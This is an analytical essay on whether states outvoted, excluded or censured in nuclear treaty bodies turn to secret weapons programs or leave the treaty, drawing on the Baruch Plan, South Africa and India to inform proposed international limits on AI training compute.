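# Clandestine programs and treaty exit by states outvoted on strategic technology

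## How a state loses a decision on strategic technology, and what it can do next

A state that joins a treaty on a dangerous technology accepts that other states will sometimes decide against it. They may outvote it, refuse it equipment, keep it off a committee or declare it in breach. Several states that lost such decisions also ran secret weapons programs. Losing may have pushed them into secrecy, in which case treaty designers should be wary of letting states be outvoted on matters they care about. But these states may have wanted the technology anyway and would have hidden the work whatever was decided. Voting rules would then matter less, and most of the effort should go into finding hidden programs.

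Some proposals would cap the computing power used to train AI systems and let an international body decide when the cap may rise. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, for example, Finke (2026) considers a council of experts whose approval signatories would need before raising the cap. A government that wanted to exceed the cap but could not persuade the council would face much the same choice as the governments in the nuclear and biological cases.

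### Four ways to lose, four ways to respond

A regime is a treaty and the bodies that apply it. An adverse decision is any formal decision in a regime that goes against a state, and there are four kinds.

A state is *outvoted* when a vote passes over its objection. The effect on the state depends on whether the result binds it, and often it does not. The main nuclear treaty, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office), lets a majority of the parties approve an amendment, but the amendment binds only those that ratify it. Under the 1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an amendment binds every member once two-thirds of those voting have approved it and two-thirds of all members have accepted it, though the same article lets a member that will not accept the change leave the agency.

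A *vetoed* state fails because one member with a special right votes no, no matter how many others agree. A veto leaves the existing rules unchanged. It hurts the state most when it needed permission, and much less when it only wanted a new rule.

A state is *excluded* when a rule or decision shuts it out of a body, a status or a supply. Under the NPT, for example, only a state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, so any country that tested later can join only by giving up its weapons. Exclusion can also cut off supply, because members may not export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for producing it, to a state without nuclear-weapon status unless inspectors can account for the material.

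A *censured* state receives a formal finding that it broke the rules. Inspectors first report a suspected breach, and governments then vote on what to call it. If the breach is hidden work, the program almost by definition began before the censure. Censure is therefore weak evidence of whether lost votes start secret programs, although a state's behavior afterward may show whether they make such programs grow.

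The losing state can then respond in four ways:

- It can *comply*, and do without what it wanted.
- It can *contest* the decision, which means staying in the regime and resisting openly. That runs from argument and litigation to refusing inspectors or threatening to leave.
- It can make an *open exit*, an announced withdrawal that usually relies on the treaty's exit clause.
- It can start or continue a *clandestine program*, development that it hides from the regime, whether or not it is a member.

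Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, distinguishes leaving a treaty from secretly violating it, two acts that scholars of international relations had long grouped together as defection. A state that leaves under a treaty's own exit clause acts lawfully and publicly, and it loses its influence inside the regime along with its duties. A state that cheats in secret keeps its seat and its benefits until it is caught. Because secret cheating is often feasible, Helfer argues, a state that announces its departure and opens itself to scrutiny shows a kind of respect for the rules.

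Exit can also be a bargaining move. Helfer borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that leaving, or threatening to leave, can strengthen a member's voice. The United States quit the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined after pressing both to change. The Soviet Union and its allies had done something similar in the 1950s with those two bodies and the World Health Organization. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body with other pro-whaling states, and came back in 2002. None of these bodies restricted weapons, so the examples are better evidence that exits can be reversed than that a state seeking a bomb would choose to leave.

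The responses overlap in practice. In Vestnik Kavkaza's Russian-language report *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*, the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said that bills to leave the NPT had been drafted and registered and were awaiting a decision by the country's leadership. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the government had made no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations as a member. This counts as contesting as long as Iran stays in the treaty. A state can also contest in public while hiding work, then exit once someone discovers it.

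### The nuclear bargain

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, sets different duties for members with and without nuclear weapons. Members with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them to anyone, and not to help states that have none to make or acquire them. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them.

Only the second group must accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Safeguards cover all source material (such as natural uranium) and special fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium) in all peaceful nuclear activities on a member's territory or under its control. A member joining today must start negotiating a safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring it into force within eighteen months.

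In return, the members without weapons get two things. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member, including those with weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who both helped negotiate the treaty, point out that enriching uranium for peaceful purposes does not violate it as its members have long understood it. Enrichment can also produce material for a bomb, so a member can build much of what it would need for a weapon openly, under inspection and within its rights, and would have less work to hide.

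### From inspectors to the Security Council

A 35-state Board of Governors runs the IAEA between the yearly meetings of all member states. The members elect 22 of these states, spread by region. The outgoing Board fills the other seats with the members most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and in each region. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. Decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting, except on the budget and any questions the Board reserves for a two-thirds vote. A quorum is two-thirds of the Board, so 13 votes can be enough if only 24 governors attend.

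Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the breach at once and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The decision to report a state to the Council is called a *referral*. If the state still does not correct the breach, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. The full membership can also suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation. These penalties have little effect on a state that no longer depends on outside help.

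Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but in practice governments can wait. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* breaks the procedure into steps and notes that the Board can take the last three one at a time or together. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not refer it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, in a separate resolution. That resolution passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions; Russia, China and Niger voted against.

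Only the Security Council can turn a referral into binding measures such as sanctions, and its voting rules differ from the Board's. Except on procedural matters, a decision needs nine votes from the fifteen members and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member can abstain if it dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it. Russia and China could not stop the Iran referral in the Board, where their votes counted the same as any other member's, but either could veto Council action on it. A state backed by a permanent member can therefore lose a Board vote badly and face little penalty from the Council, and any estimate of how a censure will affect a state has to account for this.

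### The legal way out

A member can leave the NPT under Article X if it concludes that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the Security Council, and the notice must identify those events.

Bunn and Timerbaev trace the wording of the NPT's withdrawal clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground. The American and British negotiators brought a draft to Moscow that listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and dangerous tests by a state outside the treaty, by which they probably meant China. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, held that any country could drop obligations that had become contrary to its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to hint at China. The negotiators compromised on the phrase "extraordinary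 events." When the two superpowers reused the clause for the NPT, they added the requirements to notify the Security Council and state the reasons for leaving.

It remains disputed whether anyone can overrule a state that invokes the clause. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty, argue that the negotiators wanted the other members and the Council to judge the stated reasons, and that the Council may delay or prevent an exit that threatens the peace. The United States told the treaty's 2005 review conference that withdrawal was a sovereign right. The text supports the American position more than Bunn and Timerbaev allow, because the test is what the departing state itself "decides". The drafting history is also mixed. The Anglo-American draft of the test ban would have let a departing state call a conference of the parties to assess the situation, but the final text omitted this.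 Even without Article X, the Council can act against any threat to the peace under the UN Charter if nine members vote in favor and no permanent member vetoes the action. A veto can therefore protect a departing state as well as a censured one.

Most treaties have some kind of exit clause. For those that don't, the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies default rules, and three of its articles are relevant here.

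Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party can leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The party must also give at least twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT.

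Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused. An outvoted state would struggle to use this article, because it accepted the voting rules when it joined and could have foreseen losing a vote. A state censured for secret work would have an even weaker case, because its own breach led to the censure.

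A state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, as North Korea did in 1993 with one day left. Once the exit takes effect, the state no longer has to carry out its treaty obligations, but it remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It is less settled what should happen to reactors and material the state obtained as a member. In 2005 the European Union proposed that they stay restricted to peaceful use, under safeguards, after a withdrawal. That year's review conference ended without agreement on this or any other proposal about exit. A state could therefore spend years acquiring technology under Article IV, then leave on three months' notice with no agreement on which obligations still applied to that technology.

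### Which came first

For each historical case, the questions are when the state lost the decision, when the secret work began, and what else changed around that time. The decision cannot have started work that was already under way. If the work began afterwards, the decision may have been the cause, but so may a war, a hostile neighbor's new weapon, a change of leader or an offer from a foreign supplier. The argument for blaming the decision is much stronger if direct evidence, such as minutes or testimony, shows that officials connected the two.

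The test is crude. Programs rarely begin on one day, so the answer can depend on whether an early research group or an order to build a weapon counts as the start. A government that expects to lose may begin to hide work before the vote. A decision that did not start a program may still have enlarged it or made it more secret, so the dates of any later expansion also matter.

The cases that get studied are also a skewed sample. Historians know about the programs that somebody exposed or that governments later admitted. States that lost a vote and quietly complied attract far less attention, and undiscovered programs do not appear in the record. The famous cases can show whether secret work followed a lost decision in those countries, but not how often losing states turn to secrecy. Estimating that rate would require a count of all the states that lost.

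## The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan, 1946 to 1949

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve members and asked it how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. That December the Commission adopted a report based on an American plan, over Soviet objections. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The secret program that produced it was well under way before the United States had a plan for the Commission to vote on, so losing the vote did not prompt it.

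### Two plans in opposite order

The American plan began as a State Department report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the committee behind it. The committee's consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not control the technology. They wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants. President Truman made the financier Bernard Baruch the American delegate, and Baruch revised the report and presented his version on 14 June.

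In the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the Authority own or manage all nuclear activity "potentially dangerous to world security". It would license and inspect all other nuclear activity, and only it could research atomic explosives. This would have made cheating easier to recognize. Inspectors would not have needed to work out why a government was running a dangerous plant, since only the Authority could lawfully run one.

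The Authority would spread its plants around the world, and a government might seize the ones on its soil. Baruch estimated that such a government could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. He therefore wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance and to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them. Acheson and Lilienthal had not recommended anything this strong (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

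Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only when a control system was working and punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of these negotiations as a precedent for governing AI and other technologies, call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium and facilities in an opening survey, while the United States would have given up little at that stage and could still have walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets' only two cards were American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

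Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy all they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. Two committees under the Security Council would organize the exchange of information and oversee the agreement, and the veto would apply to both. A violation would be a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. The United States would have had to destroy its arsenal before anyone had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not building one.

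Each plan thus required the other side to take the first hard-to-reverse step. Perhaps neither government expected agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians regard Gromyko's plan as propaganda, and perhaps also as a way to learn about the American program. They add that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for show.

### The dispute over the veto

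Baruch argued that punishment was the central issue and that a great power able to veto its own punishment had little reason to fear it. But without a veto, Moscow could expect to lose most of the votes that mattered to it, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any control body to be American in practice.

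Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that Baruch should not have made an issue of the veto, because it was close to irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, they reasoned, the other members could respond as they saw fit, even by going to war, and a veto in the Council would not stop them. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that UN delegates were also privately complaining that the veto clause was "unrealistic". By then Baruch had told the American public how important the clause was, which left him little room to give way.

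The critics were probably right about a great power openly building bombs. Their argument is weaker for the Authority's ordinary work, such as deciding where to send inspectors or build a plant. The report that the Commission eventually adopted recommended barring the veto on these decisions as well as on punishment. A state that disliked such a decision would hardly go to war over it, so the voting rule could have settled the matter.

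### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission voted on 30 December. In a cable sent home that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), gave the result as ten in favor, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko had opened the meeting by objecting that the report did not put the control system under the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. He asked the Commission to drop the draft and consider the American proposals item by item. The Australian delegate replied that this would throw away six months of work, and suggested that the two opponents abstain and list the passages they disliked.

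Peter Kihss gave the same count in his story for the next day's *New York Herald Tribune*, included in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, and added that observers expected Gromyko to fight the veto ban in the Security Council. The Commission's chairman sent the report to the Council on 31 December, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). Some later accounts confuse the vote with the referral. The Carnegie Endowment and OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US Energy Department history, date the vote to the 31st, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council.

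The difference matters because the Commission could only recommend. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the plan failed because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council. Even a Council without vetoes would have struggled to put the plan into effect, because the report called for a treaty and Moscow could have declined to sign. The majority had outvoted the Soviet Union in a body that could not bind it, so the Soviets lost an argument and some goodwill but kept the rights and supplies they already had.

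The Council asked for a second report in March 1947, but OSTI judged that the plan had already failed by then. In June 1948, when the United States wanted to suspend the Commission's work, the delegates were still disputing the order of steps. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records the Ukrainian delegate, Dmitry Manuilsky, joking that if Chicago decided to stop slaughtering cattle, the butchers would object that the city must first control the ore used to make their knives. But a city can easily see whether its slaughterhouses are open. Baruch wanted to control the ore because, once a state had enough bomb material, the others might have very little time to react.

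### The Soviet program before and after the vote

On 28 September 1942, the State Defense Committee, which ran the Soviet war effort, issued an order to organize uranium work. Spies in Britain and the United States supplied technical information. According to the Wilson Center's history of this espionage, Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, framed the requests for information, and at first only he was competent to judge what Klaus Fuchs and the other spies sent back. The stolen material was useful because the Soviet Union already had a program able to use it.

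After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin made the bomb a crash program. A decree of 20 August 1945 set up a Special Committee under Lavrentii Beria to run it, almost ten months before Baruch's speech and sixteen months before the vote. The program also got help from the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the United States had built the bomb, which the American government published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

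During the 1946 negotiations, Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the decree and 32 months after the vote.

The vote therefore cannot have started the Soviet program. It might have enlarged the program, but Stalin had already made the bomb an urgent priority, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that both countries' programs continued unhindered during the negotiations. Soviet diplomacy and the bomb program were also not fully separate, since the Special Committee evidently helped draft the UN delegation's instructions.

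The Soviet bomb program was secret, but no treaty yet forbade it. The later Soviet biological weapons program, by contrast, violated a ban that the Soviet Union had helped to write. The bomb program was easier to hide because the Americans did little to uncover it. Leslie Groves, who had led the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years. He thought they lacked good uranium and that the United States could corner the world supply, but he kept that effort secret, so few officials could challenge his estimate. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed a program to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science administrators, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

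### Could a different rule have changed Stalin's course?

The best evidence on Soviet intentions comes from cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the last three months of 1946. In October Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet offer, all within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed two days later.

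Holloway doubts that this movement in the negotiations was a missed opportunity. He argues that the cables show close attention to the talks, but not that Stalin or Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan served that purpose. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". His recollection after so long is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the timing of the crash program and what historians know of Stalin's hostility to foreign inspectors.

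If Baruch had conceded the veto, he would have met one of Gromyko's three objections and partly met another. The order of disarmament would not have changed, and the Americans would still have kept their bombs until the end. Nor would the concession have solved a problem that Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed where the Soviet facilities were, at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs and some American generals favored a preventive attack. Any inspections weak enough for Stalin to accept would have told the Americans too little. No voting rule removes that conflict, though the question of who holds a veto comes up again in proposals for approving AI scale-up.

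The case for a missed chance is stronger for the period before the crash program. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb and open talks on controlling it, but neither did. In September 1945 the retiring secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed a direct bargain in which the Soviets would refrain from building a bomb and the West would share peaceful technology and agree not to use its own bombs. The proposal confused his colleagues, some of whom thought he wanted to give the bomb away. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. These possibilities are worth taking seriously, but they depend on earlier candor, a different offer or a different leader, not on a different voting rule.

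### How far one case can take us

Many of the lessons Zaidi and Dafoe draw from the episode concern how governments make policy about a frightening new technology. Radical ideas can become official policy, as when the United States offered, on conditions, to give up a weapon that no other country had. Hard-headed officials may support such ideas and drop them within months, as Truman and Baruch did. Secrecy lets a few people win arguments that nobody else can check. Planners may also depend too much on a technical fix. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel to make it useless for bombs, which never worked as its supporters had hoped.

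Their most pessimistic lesson is that a workable scheme may be out of reach even when the political mood is good and negotiators are willing to compromise. They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved international control in 1946, and that only very different circumstances might have.

Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single observation and advise readers to study what happened during the episode more than how it ended. That works well for the lessons about secrecy and fickle support, which can be checked against records of many separate meetings and memoranda. It works less well for the pessimistic lesson. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes pushed toward it and removing one would not have prevented it. If so, we can learn very little from the failure about any one of those causes, including the voting rule. They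 also acknowledge that their evidence is thinner on the Soviet side, and the decisive facts there concern one dictator.

The evidence from other cases is mixed. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This supports the pessimists, though less than it seems to, because great powers have seldom made a serious attempt. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a more hopeful lesson from the much weaker IAEA of 1957, suggesting that partial, targeted enforcement may be feasible where a single monopoly is not. The Soviet Union did help negotiate the agency's creation, but by then Stalin was dead, the Soviets had their own bomb, and the terms were far less demanding. The case does not show which of these changes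 made the difference.

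## South Africa and India: outvoted while outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

South Africa and India belonged to the IAEA but stayed out of the NPT, so neither had promised to forgo nuclear weapons. Both lost votes that they resented. IAEA members removed South Africa from the Board of Governors in 1977 and turned its delegates away from the annual conference in 1979. In 1996 India tried to stop a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the UN General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. South African engineers were already preparing a test site when the country lost its seat, and India had exploded a nuclear device 22 years before the Assembly voted. Neither vote can therefore have started a nuclear program, though either may have changed what the government did with the capability it already had.

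### How IAEA members excluded South Africa

South Africa, a large uranium producer, had long held the Board seat reserved for the most advanced nuclear state in its region. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the seat was safe partly because Africa and the Middle East formed one region, where the only credible alternative was Israel, which the Arab members would not accept. In 1970 the members approved a larger Board and split the region in two, despite opposition from South Africa, which saw that another African state could now replace it.

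Six years later, the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all members, asked the Board of Governors to review South Africa's designation. Its resolution of 28 September, *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), cited apartheid and the lack of any nuclear cooperation between South Africa and the rest of the continent, but did not mention weapons. In June 1977 the Board voted 19 to 13, with one abstention, to designate Egypt as Africa's most advanced nuclear state.

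Egypt had a very modest program and produced no uranium, and Fischer calls the decision "patently political". When Argentina disputed Brazil's claim to a similar seat in 1962, the Board asked three experts to weigh the evidence, but it did not do so in 1977. Egypt already held an elected seat on the Board (IAEA 1977), so the main effect of the vote was to remove South Africa.

The next dispute concerned credentials, the papers that show a delegate speaks for a government. When the General Conference met in New Delhi in December 1979, Nigeria asked it to reject South Africa's. According to the IAEA's *Examination of Delegates' Credentials* (1979), the Nigerian delegate this time cited South Africa's efforts to produce nuclear weapons as well as apartheid. A committee backed Nigeria by seven votes to six. On 5 December the full conference rejected the credentials by 49 votes to 24, with 9 abstentions,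 in a roll call that South Africa had requested.

In the debate over excluding South Africa, recorded in IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980), the Director General pointed out that the agency had inspected the country's only operating reactor since 1965, would soon inspect two power plants, and was discussing inspections at a planned commercial enrichment plant. He still hoped that South Africa would join the NPT. Pakistan's delegate replied that keeping South Africa in so that it would honor its obligations meant giving in to blackmail. Before the conference, the State Department had also opposed exclusion, warning in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Austria* that it would hurt non-proliferation.

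Finland objected that rejecting the papers amounted to suspending a member, which takes a two-thirds vote and is allowed only on narrow grounds. The 49 votes were just over two-thirds of those cast for or against, so Nigeria's side might have had enough votes for suspension, but apartheid was not among the permitted grounds. South Africa's delegate warned that members would regret the precedent. In 1982 the conference used the same method against Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor the year before, and the American and British delegations walked out.

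South Africa remained a member of the IAEA throughout. It had lost its influence and its platform, but no new rule prohibited anything it had been doing.

### The program was older than the exclusion

The table lists these decisions alongside the steps of the program. Most of the dates come from *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) and a conference talk by Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons.

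| Date | Steps in the program | Decisions against South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Minister of mines approves research on nuclear explosives | |
| 1974 | Prime Minister John Vorster approves an explosive and a test site | |
| 1976 | Engineers finish the first test shaft | United States stops supplying reactor fuel; IAEA conference questions the Board seat |
| June 1977 | | Board designates Egypt |
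| August 1977 | Government abandons the test site after satellites find it | |
| November 1977 | | UN Security Council imposes an arms embargo |
| April 1978 | Government approves a strategy of nuclear deterrence | |
| July 1979 | A committee recommends building seven weapons | |
| November 1979 | Engineers fit a device with highly enriched uranium for the first time | |
| December 1979 | | IAEA conference rejects South Africa's delegates |
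| 1982 | The state arms company completes its first device | |

Vorster approved the work three years before South Africa lost its seat. It is less clear when the country decided to build weapons, because the early program was officially for peaceful explosions. The United States was then promoting nuclear explosives for construction, and South Africa had a large mining industry. Stumpf maintains that the official purpose changed to deterrence in about 1977. Officials of Armscor, the state arms company, date the change to October 1978.

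F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the program, said South Africa decided to build a deterrent "as early as 1974", and the IAEA officials who checked the country's past work gave the same year. A 1983 American intelligence report dated a formal weapons program to 1973.

De Klerk's and the inspectors' accounts imply that the government wanted weapons before any of the decisions in the table went against it. Stumpf's account puts the change of purpose at about the same time as the loss of the seat, so the vote could have contributed. Stumpf had some reason to prefer the later date, since his own organization's predecessor ran the program in its supposedly peaceful years. The program's description as peaceful is weak evidence of its purpose because, as Fischer notes, the technology is basically the same whether the explosive goes into a weapon or digs a canal. The earlier date seems more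 likely, but the evidence is poor and won't get much better, because officials destroyed the last documents on nuclear policy on the day de Klerk disclosed the program.

The discovery of the test site had a more visible effect than either IAEA vote. A Soviet satellite found the site, in the Kalahari Desert, on 30 July 1977. After a second satellite took a closer look, the Soviet Union told the United States. South African engineers had built a full-scale device and planned to test it that August with a core of depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion. They planned a nuclear test for 1978. Under foreign pressure, the government covered the shafts with concrete and left the site.

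That stopped the tests but not the program. On 29 September, according to the Wilson Center's summary of IAEA's *One Hundred and Ninety-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1977), South Africa's representative told the conference that his country did not intend to develop nuclear weapons. Seven months later the government approved its deterrent strategy. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened South African territory, the government would privately tell the United States or another power about the weapons, hoping for help. If no help came, it would announce the weapons publicly or test one.

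### What the participants gave as their reasons

Stumpf's explanation begins with security. Portugal withdrew from Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975, eventually numbering 50,000. Other countries were restricting arms sales to South Africa, so its government expected to face an attack alone.

But the Cuban build-up and the loss of the Board seat both came too late to explain an approval given in 1974. Only the collapse of Portuguese rule, which began with a coup in Lisbon that April, came early enough that it could have played a part. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with the country's nuclear policymakers and found only weak support for the security explanation, because the threat was remote. Events in Angola more convincingly explain why South Africa adopted a deterrent strategy in 1978 than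 why it started work on an explosive.

Stumpf also describes a nuclear dispute with the United States. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for the SAFARI research reactor, even though the IAEA inspected the reactor. South Africa had paid in advance, and the United States kept the payment until 1981. After Congress tightened export rules in 1978, the United States also refused to release uranium it had already enriched for South Africa's Koeberg power station, but still billed the South African utility for the enrichment. The IAEA was to inspect Koeberg too. The South Africans could reasonably conclude that accepting inspections did not secure their supplies.

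The fuel cutoff, which was meant to discourage proliferation, also gave South Africa's pilot enrichment plant a civilian purpose. The plant, which made the uranium for the bombs and was not inspected by the IAEA, began making fuel for SAFARI too.

Stumpf argues that the exclusions and the fuel disputes convinced the government that the sanctions were about apartheid, and that joining the NPT without political reform would therefore be "worthless". He does not claim that losing the Board seat led to the bomb. His argument is believable, because other states were not going to share technology with South Africa or treat it as a respected member while apartheid lasted. The exclusions probably did little to make the government want weapons, but they reduced what it could gain by giving them up.

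There is also no sign that the second exclusion enlarged the program. The recommendation to build seven weapons came five months before the New Delhi vote. President P. W. Botha confirmed the seven-weapon limit in 1985, and output never exceeded what the enrichment plant could support. South Africa completed six devices and part of a seventh.

### Why South Africa disarmed

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and told his senior advisers that South Africa would have to dismantle both apartheid and its nuclear weapons to end its isolation. The security reasons for keeping the weapons were also disappearing. NTI, a nonprofit that tracks weapons programs, cites the departure of Cuban forces from Angola, Namibia's independence and the end of the Soviet Union among the reasons for disarming, though the Soviet collapse came too late to have influenced the decision.

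The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990. Technicians began taking the first bomb apart that July and had essentially finished by June 1991. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed an inspection agreement in September. De Klerk told parliament on 24 March 1993 that the country had built and destroyed nuclear bombs. Stumpf argues that he broke no rule by waiting, because the treaty applies only from the day a state joins.

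Isolation may therefore have made the NPT look pointless to South Africa while apartheid lasted, but attractive once de Klerk had decided to end apartheid, because joining would help end the isolation. An early sign of this came in 1987, when members again tried to remove South Africa from the IAEA. A source close to the American delegation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Pretoria Staying in Atomic Energy Body*, said that South Africa's willingness to sign the treaty had increased its support. South Africa regained its Board seat in 1995, with Egypt's agreement. It is hard to say how much the exclusion contributed to South Africa's decision to join, because the external threat was disappearing at the same time, as was the political system that had provoked the exclusion.

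### India's bomb before the test ban

Stumpf complained that the IAEA had taken no comparable action against India, which tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. Fischer's account supports him. At the Board's meeting that June, every governor who spoke except India's expressed concern, but none suggested condemning the test. India described the test as a peaceful explosion that might be useful in mining and earth-moving, and said it had violated no treaty or agreement. Canada disagreed, because the plutonium came from a reactor it had supplied for peaceful use.

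India's test helped persuade the United States to adopt the 1978 export law that held up the fuel for Koeberg. The test thus contributed to one of the grievances Stumpf gives for South Africa's refusal to join the NPT.

India did not test again for 24 years, but its scientists kept working. By the early 1990s it could probably have assembled a small number of weapons for delivery by aircraft. It had tested too late to join the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state, and its governments kept what they called the nuclear option, neither declaring an arsenal nor giving up the right to one.

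### How the test ban got past India's objection

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that had 61 members by mid-1996 and decides by consensus. India had been calling for an end to testing since 1954 and had supported opening the talks. Its position hardened after May 1995, when NPT members extended that treaty indefinitely without setting a deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm.

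India now wanted the test ban tied to a timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons. It also objected that the text banned explosions but left the nuclear powers free to improve their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India could not sign the treaty as it stood.

The dispute then turned to the clause on entry into force. Article XIV of the draft listed 44 states with nuclear reactors, and all of them had to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India was on the list, along with Pakistan and Israel. Britain, China and Russia had pressed hardest for this requirement because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to develop their weapons. If some of the 44 had still not ratified three years after the treaty opened for signature, the states that had ratified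 could hold a conference and decide by consensus on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification.

Read literally, the clause did not oblige India to do anything. A treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it, so India would stay free to test. The clause even let India keep the whole treaty from taking effect by refusing to ratify it, a power that few outvoted states have.

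Indian officials read it differently. They had already said that they would not sign, and the other negotiators had nonetheless written a treaty that could not take effect unless India changed its mind. Every state that wanted the ban would have a reason to press India, and a future conference would be looking for ways to do so. The officials feared that "measures" might come to include sanctions. That fear was probably exaggerated, since the conference would need consensus and would lack the Security Council's power to impose sanctions. But India could come under pressure without formal sanctions, as it knew from the export controls that followed its 1974 test. Indian officials indicated that they might let the text go forward if the negotiators dropped the requirement that India join, but the negotiators declined to reopen the issue.

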